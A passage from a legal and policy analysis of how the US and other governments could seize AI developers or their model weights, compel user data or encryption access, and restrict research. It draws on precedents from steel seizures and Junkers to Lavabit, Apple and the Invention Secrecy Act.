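Congress can also weaken a president's case by considering a power and rejecting it. Black noted that Congress had refused in 1947 to authorise seizures in labour emergencies. The Cairo Review reports that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If Congress rejected such a power, opponents would cite that vote against a president who later seized a lab.

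Legal delay would harm an AI developer more than it harmed the steel companies. A district judge ruled for the companies 22 days after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, and the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on day 55. The companies then got their mills back, but a ruling for an AI developer would not undo any copying of its model weights.

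A president can avoid the problem by getting a statute first, which can be quick. The telephone bill of 1918 became law in 19 days. In Britain in April 2025, ministers feared that Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, would let the last blast furnaces at Scunthorpe go cold. They recalled Parliament for a Saturday sitting, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day. The Act let ministers direct how the plant was run, and enter it by force if necessary, while Jingye remained the owner.

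### What the government would have to pay

When the US government takes property permanently, courts usually set compensation at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. For a temporary taking, the usual measure is rent, but compensation can be higher. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the business lost customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that compensation had to account for that loss as well as for the building and machines. An AI developer whose customers moved to a rival during a seizure would rely on that case.

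The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and objected when the agency used the data to evaluate other companies' applications. The Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that state law treats as property. Much of a trade secret's value comes from keeping others from using it, so disclosure or use by others can destroy that value.

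But Monsanto won only in part. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking this promise could be a taking. After 1978 the law openly allowed the agency to use and disclose much of the data, so a company that submitted data on those terms had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and no claim. The Court also refused to stop the agency from using the data, leaving Monsanto to sue for money afterwards.

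A developer that guards its weights closely would therefore have a good claim if officials copied them. Its claim would be weaker if Congress first required developers to deposit a copy of their weights as a condition of selling powerful models, and the developer then complied. The developer could cite a 2015 case in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit granted in exchange for part of the growers' crop. But the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and the government would argue that frontier models are more like pesticides.

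Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the US government and its authorised contractors may use any invention covered by a US patent without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". This power would be of limited use against an AI developer. Patents are public, so the government can read them and copy the methods they describe, but developers keep their weights and many of their training methods secret, and the right to use a patented invention would not give the government access to them.

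The law on compensation is least settled when the seizure is illegal. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. The Supreme Court answered that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials had taken unlawfully. If the government seized a developer without statutory authority, the owners would therefore have a strong case for getting the company back but a less certain one for damages.

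### A price for Anthropic

Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth's deadline for the company ran out. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for the DPA, according to the Congressional Research Service. That amount would buy about 8% of Anthropic at the February valuation.

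The request also sets aside most of the money for other uses, with $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. That leaves about $11.6 billion for everything else. The Pentagon could not save up either, because the law caps the unspent balance of the DPA's main fund at $750 million at the end of each year.

The February valuation is now far too low. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is $67 billion annualised. Frontier labs were trading at about 25 times revenue in early 2026, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab. At that multiple, Anthropic would be worth about $1.7 trillion, or 55 times the DPA request. Investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company grows, but even at ten times revenue the price would be about $670 billion,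 or 22 times the request.

| Basis of valuation | Value of Anthropic | Multiple of the $30.4 billion request |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 valuation | $380 billion | 12.5 |
| 10 times current annual revenue | $670 billion | 22 |
| 25 times current annual revenue | $1.7 trillion | 55 |

The Pentagon therefore could not buy Anthropic with its own budget, and full nationalisation would need a vote in Congress. But the price does not rule out nationalisation. Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the banks in October 2008, within weeks of the crash. The government also doesn't have to pay before it takes a company. An owner who wins a takings case is normally paid from a permanent fund for court judgments, often years later.

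The ratio makes cheaper forms of taking more attractive. If officials copied the weights, kept them secret and used them only for military work, Anthropic could go on selling to everyone else. The government would argue that the company had lost only the fee that the Pentagon would otherwise have paid. The $200 million ceiling on the 2025 contract is a rough guide to that fee, and the February valuation was 1,900 times larger. Anthropic would answer that the government had destroyed its right to decide who may hold the weights, and that this right is worth far more than one customer's fee. No court has had to value such a claim.

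A government could also push the price down before it buys. Courts normally disregard a drop in value caused by the prospect of the taking, but they might count a drop caused by an earlier export order or blacklisting, especially if the government had given separate reasons for that measure.

### Junkers, 1933

Hugo Junkers built the first all-metal aircraft during the First World War, and by the 1920s his works at Dessau were among the most advanced in the world. He was a liberal with pacifist leanings who preferred building airliners to bombers. His companies ran out of money in the Depression, and in 1932 he sold his profitable water-heater business to Bosch to pay creditors. He was already financially weak when the Nazis came to power in January 1933.

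Hermann Göring's new aviation ministry wanted to build a bomber force without Hugo Junkers in charge. It went after his patents first. Junkers held them personally and licensed them to his factories, so anyone who took only the factories would still have needed his permission to build his aircraft. Prosecutors threatened to charge him with treason over his dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1920s, even though the German army had encouraged those dealings. In June 1933 he signed the patents over to the manufacturing companies, and in October, under the same threat, he gave up 51% of their shares.

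Hugo Junkers lost his company and his inventions, and the authorities barred him from Dessau and kept him under house arrest in Bavaria. He died there in February 1935, while the state was still negotiating for the family's remaining interests. His widow then sold them to the state. Because the state already controlled the company and had threatened Junkers with prison, the price is poor evidence of what the business was worth.

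Most of the engineers stayed. Ernst Zindel, who had designed the Ju 52 transport, continued to lead aircraft design, and the company then built the Ju 87 dive bomber and the Ju 88. Its engine division later built the first mass-produced jet engine. From the state's point of view, the takeover worked, and losing the founder did not noticeably slow the company. But German aircraft engineers had few other possible employers, and by then nearly all of those depended on the same ministry.

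### Power Jets, 1944

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. The Air Ministry showed little interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 rather than pay a £5 renewal fee. The following year he and two former RAF officers founded Power Jets with a small amount of private money. Their first engine ran in April 1937, and a British aircraft flew with one of their engines in May 1941.

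By then the company depended on the government for nearly all its money, and the state later used this dependence to put pressure on it. Ministers had also passed Whittle's designs to larger manufacturers, first Rover and then Rolls-Royce, so Power Jets had little left to bargain with. Whittle himself proposed that the government nationalise the whole jet engine industry. In 1944 Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, nationalised only Power Jets and left its much bigger competitors in private hands.

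The government paid £135,500. Whittle's two partners received nearly £47,000 each, and the outside investors got back about three times what they had put in. Whittle had no part in the sale because he had already offered to give up his shares, feeling that a serving officer should not profit from work done at public expense. In 1948 a royal commission awarded him £100,000, tax-free.

The research team that had started Britain's jet industry stayed together through the change of owner, but broke up after the government limited it to research. The private manufacturers had objected to a state competitor, and the government decided that the nationalised company should stop building engines. It merged the company into a new National Gas Turbine Establishment in 1946. Whittle resigned in protest, and 16 of his engineers left too. Britain still had a strong jet industry, mostly at Rolls-Royce.

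### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that go into almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in stages from 2018 for several billion dollars, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became its chief executive. In 2025 the Dutch government came to suspect that Zhang was moving Nexperia's technology, money and production capacity to China. American officials added to the pressure that June by telling the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape American trade restrictions on Wingtech.

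On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or staff, or changing its management, without his consent, but it did not take any shares.

The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles company disputes, took the more drastic step after Nexperia's own European executives asked it to intervene. They accused Zhang of making Nexperia order up to $200 million of silicon wafers from another company of his when it needed less than half that amount. In early October the chamber suspended him, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent custodian. Wingtech remained the legal owner, but it could no longer vote those shares or choose who ran the company.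 It received no payment and has threatened to claim up to $8 billion under an investment treaty.

The Dutch state could not control the part of Nexperia outside its territory. The company makes most of its wafers in Europe, but a plant in Dongguan, China, turned about 70% of the company's output into finished chips. On 4 October the Chinese government banned exports from that plant. Carmakers on several continents ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production in Mexico. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff to ignore instructions from the Netherlands, and the Dutch head office stopped sending it wafers. China then allowed some exports to resume, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

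The court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into the company's management and kept Zhang suspended. Most of the engineers in Europe had stayed in their jobs, but in practice Nexperia had split in two, with the designs and wafer factories on one side and most of the finishing work on the other.

### What the cases predict for an AI developer

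The German government needed Junkers' patents first because his factories were of limited use without them. The equivalent for an AI developer is the model weights, so a government that expected resistance would try to secure those first, and it would not need the founder's signature to do so. If it also wanted legal control of Anthropic, forcing the transfer of the co-founders' special share would come closest to the 51% stake taken from Junkers, although the independent trust would still have influence over the board.

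Seized weights may not stay valuable for long. In jhallard's essay imagining an escalation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a model that the government obtains by force falls behind the best commercial systems within three months and may trail much of the market within a year. jhallard accepts that many military uses can tolerate this lag, because armed forces often prefer a reliable older system. It would matter more in cyber warfare, where a small lead is a large advantage.

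The government would need to keep the company's staff to stay at the frontier. In the historical cases, staff did not leave simply because the state took control. Junkers' engineers stayed under a dictatorship, AT&T's staff stayed under Burleson, and Whittle's team stayed for almost two years, then broke up when the government took away the work its members cared about. AI researchers could leave more easily than any of these employees, because California does not enforce non-compete agreements and many senior researchers are already rich.

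In jhallard's scenario, the government forces the company to remove a model's refusals, and the first people to leave are senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. This is a thought experiment, but it fits what happened at Power Jets. Their departure would also be bad for safety, because the government would have a powerful model and fewer of the people who knew how to control it.

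Unlike Whittle's engine in 1946, a frontier model can help build its successor by writing much of the software. The essay argues that this makes labs fragile, because a lab that falls behind also loses its best tool. But a government that seized the weights would acquire the same tool and, with enough computers, might replace departing staff more easily than the Ministry of Aircraft Production could. It would still lack the departed staff's judgement about which experiments to run.

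The Nexperia case suggests a further limit on state control of any developer with important staff or data centres abroad. The home state can replace the management quickly, but staff abroad may stop following orders, and another government may encourage them to do so.

The Cairo Review argues that a sudden American takeover is unlikely because it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. That seems right about taking ownership of a company, but not about taking a copy of its model weights. If the government also wanted the next model, its best precedent would be the telephone takeover, with managers left in their jobs, investors' income guaranteed and official control limited to the few decisions the government cared about.

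## Orders to hand over data or build access

Governments rarely seize technology companies, but they order them to hand over data every day. Some orders cover only data the company already holds, such as a user's saved conversations with a chatbot. Others require the company to keep collecting data, by saving what it would otherwise delete or by passing on new messages as they arrive. The most intrusive orders require it to change its product, for example by weakening its encryption, so that officials can get in. Storing little data limits what a developer can hand over, but it doesn't protect the developer from an order to start saving data or to build a way in.

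### American orders for users' data

American officials can choose between several instruments, which differ in who has to approve them and whether the company may talk about them.

| Order | Who approves it | What it reaches | Does it gag the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or agency | A user's name, address, payment details and log-in times | Only if a judge adds a gag |
| Court order for records | A judge, on specific facts | Other records about a user, but not contents | Only if a judge adds a gag |
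| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Contents of messages and files | Only if a judge adds a gag |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | A user's name, address, length of service and billing records | Yes, if the FBI certifies a risk |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under a programme a secret court has approved | Communications of foreigners abroad | Yes |
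| Defense Production Act demand | The president or an agency acting for him | Information, reports, records and inspection of property | No |

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs subpoenas, court orders and warrants for users' data. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant only for messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or less. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution also protects older email, and the Justice Department now gets warrants for email of any age.

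This law may not cover chatbot conversations, and courts have barely considered the question. It covers messaging services and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, and a hosted AI model is plausibly a processing service. But the rules for processing services are written for data that a company holds solely to provide the service, and an AI developer may also train on conversations or study them for signs of misuse. If the law did not apply, users could have less protection, because a prosecutor might try an ordinary subpoena and leave the user to argue that the Constitution requires a warrant. In practice, investigators have used warrants, as federal agents did in 2025 to get a ChatGPT user's account data in a child-abuse case.

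Under the same act, officials can make a company preserve a copy of existing data for 90 days, renewable once, just by asking. Courts can go further. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September. A private litigant requested that order, but a court order requested by a government would override a developer's promise to delete data just as easily.

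The FBI cannot use national security letters to obtain the contents of messages. The letters matter mainly because the FBI can gag recipients without a judge's approval. A recipient can demand a court review but must keep quiet in the meantime. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and could not publish the full list of what the FBI had asked for until 2015. Companies may publish the number of letters they receive only in bands, such as 0 to 499.

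American investigators can obtain data that providers store abroad. In 2013 they served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal in 2016, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. A provider must now produce users' data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever that data is stored. The rule also applies to foreign providers that do enough business in the United States for its courts to have jurisdiction over them.

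Congress accepted that such an order could make a company break another country's law. In findings reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018), it proposed international agreements to resolve the conflict. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Where an agreement is in force, a company can ask a court to cancel an order if the user is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would risk breaking the partner country's law. If the other country has no agreement, the company has to rely on judges' general willingness to respect foreign law.

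### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) authorizes ongoing collection of the communications of foreigners abroad. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. If the court approves the procedures, the two officials can direct companies to help with the collection, and no judge approves the individual targets. Messages that Americans send to a target are collected too. Section 702 would probably cover a foreign user's conversations with an American chatbot, though no published ruling deals with them.

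In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help, after the secret court decided that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, was not an "electronic communication service provider". The new definition covers any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Justice Department told Congress that it would apply the new definition only to the type of company in that case, but a later administration could drop that assurance. The change lets the government approach the owner of a data centre that an AI developer rents, without involving the developer.

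Congress failed to renew Section 702, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), companies must still obey existing directives until they expire, and the secret court can hold a company in contempt for ignoring one. The court last approved the programme in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

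*Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to renew the section through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement first, and one Senate bill would also narrow the 2024 definition. Two Republican committee chairmen have instead asked the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance if needed to fill the gap. Such an order could tell the National Security Agency what to collect, but it is doubtful that it could make an unwilling company help, for the reasons the Supreme Court gave in *Youngstown*.

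### Yahoo's secret case

In November 2007 Yahoo refused to obey directives under the Protect America Act, the law that preceded section 702, arguing that warrantless surveillance violated its users' constitutional rights. The act expired in February 2008, while the case was under way, but the secret court held that directives issued before then still bound the company. The court ordered Yahoo to comply in April. According to the Brennan Center, Congress later strengthened the wording the court had relied on, which leaves companies with even less room to refuse in 2026.

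Yahoo appealed and asked to wait for the result before handing anything over. The government responded by asking the court to fine it $250,000 a day, doubling every week. The maximum fine under the DPA is $10,000. Yahoo's total would have been about $26 million after four weeks and about $7.2 billion after twelve, more than its 2007 revenue. At the same rate, the total would pass Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion in the fourteenth week.

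Yahoo began complying in May 2008 and lost its appeal in August. The appeals court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that left out the company's name. The public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo was the company that had appealed, and learned about the threatened fine in September 2014, when the government released some 1,500 pages from the case.

### Lavabit's keys

Lavabit was an encrypted email service with about 410,000 users. In the summer of 2013, the FBI obtained an order to record whom one of them was writing to. That user, whose name was kept secret, was Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency documents that year. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not comply to the FBI's satisfaction, a court ordered him to surrender the private keys that protected the traffic of all his users. He offered to extract the data on the one account himself, but the government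 did not accept.

Levison first handed over the keys on paper, in print too small to use. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in electronic form. He gave in after two days and closed the company the next day, 8 August 2013. The gag order prevented him from telling his customers why.

An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014 because Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court. It did not decide whether the government may take a company's master keys to reach one customer. Closing his service protected his users' future messages, but a frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments could hardly close.

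### Apple and the FBI

After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn this feature off and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people between two and four weeks, and refused.

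The order to Apple relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support powers they already have. The government argued that it had a valid warrant for the phone and that only Apple could make the warrant effective. Apple answered that no law required it to build a tool to break its own security, and that investigators would want to use the same tool on many other phones.

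In a parallel drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge sided with Apple on 29 February. Rozenshtein quotes the judge's conclusion that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". A 1994 law makes telephone companies build networks that police can tap, but exempts "information services". The judge took that exemption as evidence that Congress had decided against imposing such a duty on companies like Apple. A hosted AI model would probably count as an information service too.

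The FBI paid an outside firm to unlock the San Bernardino phone and dropped the case in late March, so no appeals court ruled. The government can also seek changes to a product through FISA orders, which can require "assistance" as well as data. In 2015 Yahoo reportedly complied with a classified order by writing software that scanned all its users' incoming email for a particular string of characters. How much engineering such an order can require is unsettled in public law.

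### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for the kind of order the FBI wanted. A minister can give a telecommunications operator a "technical capability notice", which requires it to be able to help with future warrants. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance decisions, must approve it. The notice can require a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied, and it can be served on companies abroad. Officials still need a warrant to read anyone's messages.

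Before issuing a notice, the minister must consult the company and weigh the cost, the technical difficulty and the number of users affected. Once the notice is issued, the company and its staff may not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission. A notice lasts two years unless the minister renews or extends it, and the government enforces it through a civil injunction. The act's definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing", so the act probably covers a chatbot more clearly than American law does.

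In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had given Apple such a notice, covering users anywhere in the world. It targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud storage on users' own devices, so that Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant. Apple soon withdrew the feature for new users in Britain and told existing users there they would have to turn it off, but kept it elsewhere (Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*). The withdrawal may have satisfied the demand as it applied to British accounts, but it would not have satisfied a worldwide one.

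American officials objected, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China, whose intelligence law requires companies to assist the state. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had replaced the notice with one limited to British users. Apple's legal challenge to the first notice ended when that notice did, and by August 2026 Apple had filed a new challenge. The Home Office kept refusing to confirm any of this. In February 2026 Britain's information regulator, the ICO, let it decline even to say whether it held information about a notice, according to the regulator's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

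That position failed on 19 November 2026, when three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the notice existed and rejected the claim that confirming this would harm national security. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised briefings to the press, and noted that it had also let Apple brief American officials (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The contents of the notice remain secret for now.

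The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple and the government expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple will argue, among other things, that the power does not extend to interception outside Britain and cannot be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple won on the second point, a British minister would find it much harder to stop an AI developer from encrypting conversations so that its own staff could not read them.

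The government replied that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple had no such ability for users who had switched the feature on, so the notice took away a protection they already had.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers almost any company with an online service that Australians use. Agencies can ask for voluntary help, order a company to use an ability it already has, or have the attorney-general order it to build a new one. The law forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness" for other users, and lawyers still disagree about what that term means. An employee who reveals an order can go to prison for up to five years. Agencies have mostly relied on voluntary requests.

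### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The DPA's information power concerns companies themselves, so it suits questions about AI development better than surveillance law does. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president demand information and reports from any person, inspect "premises or property" and take sworn testimony. He can do so only when he needs to for administering the act, which includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. The power continues for two years after the act lapses. If Congress lets the DPA expire on 11 December, the president could, on this wording, still demand information until December 2028.

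President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used this power in October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. Developers had to report their training plans, the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports. No developer challenged the reporting duty in court, so its legality is untested.

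The act does not stop a company from announcing that it has received a demand. However, an official who wilfully publishes confidential information from a company can face a year in prison, unless the president has decided that withholding it would harm national defence (FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

### Could the government demand model weights?

Surveillance laws are a poor fit for model weights because they cover users' data, not a developer's own property. The Stored Communications Act reaches only the contents of users' communications and records about users, and national security letters reach even less. The CLOUD Act lets the government demand data stored abroad but doesn't expand the kinds of data it can demand. The closest fit used to be section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court order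 a company to produce "any tangible things" relevant to certain security investigations. It lapsed in March 2020, and the version that replaced it covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels, storage facilities and car-rental firms.

If a developer stores its weights with a cloud provider, they are a customer's files, so investigators could serve a warrant on the provider and ask the judge for a gag order, and the developer might not find out. The developer could encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys, but the weights normally have to be decrypted on the provider's machines whenever the model runs. The main protection is that a warrant requires probable cause to believe that the files are evidence of a crime or were used in one. A government that merely wants a powerful model does not meet that test, but it might if someone used the model to carry out a serious computer break-in.

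A grand jury investigating a developer could also subpoena the weights directly. The company could not refuse on the ground that it might incriminate itself or that the file is stored abroad. In the 1980s a US court fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $25,000 a day, $1.8 million in total, for delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches. Judges will sometimes order a company to surrender its most valuable secret, as one did with Lavabit's keys, and the government cited that case against Apple in March 2016. The government suggested that if Apple did not want to write the software, it could hand over its source code and signing key and let the FBI write it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to hand over the weights and let the government retrain them.

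Still, prosecutors obtain evidence to investigate crimes. Grand jury rules restrict passing it to other agencies, with an exception for foreign intelligence. A judge could also forbid officials to run the model for anything but the investigation. A developer would have good grounds to ask for such a condition, but would have trouble checking that officials obeyed it.

Section 702 is a poor tool against an American developer because its targets must be foreigners abroad. It could work better against a foreign developer. If a Chinese developer kept its weights on American servers, the government could target the company, treat the weights as foreign intelligence, and direct the cloud provider to help. The use of section 702 to obtain a stored model is untested, and any ruling might stay classified for years.

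The DPA provides the strongest textual argument for demanding a model's weights. Weights are information, and the president may "obtain such information" as he considers necessary to administer the act. A developer would reply that the section concerns fact-finding, since it lists information alongside reports, records and testimony, and that a study of industrial capacity does not require a working copy of the product. Executive Order 14110 somewhat supports the developer, because the only details it required about the weights were who held them and how they were guarded. A court would probably uphold a demand for test results, or for an inspection in which officials test the model on the developer's own computers. It would be more sceptical of a demand to copy the weights and take them away, which would also expose the government to a claim for compensation under *Monsanto*.

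British law comes closer to covering weights expressly. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, an equipment interference warrant, the legal basis for state hacking, can authorise officials to obtain communications, data about equipment and "any other information". That wording does not exclude model weights stored on a server in London. If a minister issues the warrant, telecommunications operators must help carry it out. The warrant must be proportionate and necessary for national security or a similar purpose, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A developer suspected of no crime would have a strong argument that the warrant was disproportionate, but could make it only if it learned of the warrant in time.

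## Secrecy orders and limits on research

A government that takes a developer's model weights may also want to control the developer's future research by keeping results secret, steering researchers towards other questions or stopping the work. American law gives officials strong powers to keep a few kinds of research secret, even if the government did not fund it. Their power to stop private research is much weaker, but in late 2026 three frontier developers reportedly paused work on code-breaking because the National Security Agency (NSA) asked them to.

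### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret after its inventor applies for a patent. Under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* (35 U.S.C. 181), the Commissioner of Patents shows an application to the defence agencies if he thinks publishing it might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication "would be detrimental", the Commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. If the government already has a property interest in the invention, the agency only has to believe that publication "might" do harm. A judge doesn't have to approve the order in either case.

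An order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency says the national interest still requires secrecy. The act sets no limit on the number of renewals. Orders in force during a war last until a year after the fighting ends, and those in force during a declared national emergency last until six months after it ends.

The owner can appeal to the Commerce Secretary or petition the Patent Office to lift or loosen the order. The office forwards each petition to the relevant defence agency for a decision, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The office expects about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to change one or allow some disclosure.

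Secrecy orders vary in strictness. The mildest kind mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the owner file for patents in certain countries. A stricter kind requires the owner to treat the patent application like any other classified document.

Anyone who knowingly breaks a secrecy order by publishing the invention risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison, under the US Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The owner can also lose the patent rights and any claim to compensation. An owner who obeys can claim for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention, but only once the application otherwise qualifies for a patent. The damage is hard to prove if the inventor has never sold the product. If the owner and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the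 owner can sue for the rest.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the Patent Office's counts for five fiscal years, which end on 30 September:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
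| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video by a patent attorney, puts the latest count at 6,543 secrecy orders in force, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. The Patent Office receives about 600,000 applications a year (IPWatchdog, *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, 2025), so even in 2024 fewer than one in a thousand led to an order. Most orders cover inventions made with government money. The government does not publish its current criteria, so an AI company can't look up whether its work is at risk.

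A developer can avoid the act by keeping its work a trade secret instead of applying for a patent, because the act does not require anyone to submit trade secrets for review.

### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

Some physicists kept nuclear research secret before the government required it. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), scientists in the United States, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers in 1940. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and chose heavy water instead, but they never obtained enough of it.

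Congress put nuclear secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The act defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Information that fits this definition is restricted even if no official has marked it secret, no matter who did the work or paid for it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone at home could not lawfully show it to a colleague who lacked clearance.

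Someone who discloses restricted data with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help a foreign country can face ten years in prison. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and relied on interviews, public documents and tours of weapons plants. When the magazine sent the Department of Energy a draft to check, the department replied that parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

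Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the disputed material, first temporarily on 9 March and then by a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let just anyone build one. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. In that case, no statute authorised an injunction, and the documents were historical.

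The injunction lasted less than six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, set out much of the same information in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. The lawsuit had publicly confirmed that Morland was broadly right.

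*The Progressive* gives the government a weak precedent for restraining privately produced technical information. It is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court has decided whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional.

### Cryptography, from a letter to a lawsuit

Until the 1970s the NSA and its counterparts abroad did most of the serious work on codes. Then academics began to publish strong methods of their own, including the public-key systems that later protected internet commerce. Cryptography had no equivalent of restricted data, so officials tried to apply laws written for other purposes.

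In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the new research on cryptography. He warned that the authors might need export licences, because the arms export rules covered cryptography and foreigners would read the papers or hear the talks. Meyer wrote as a private member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. A Senate inquiry later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

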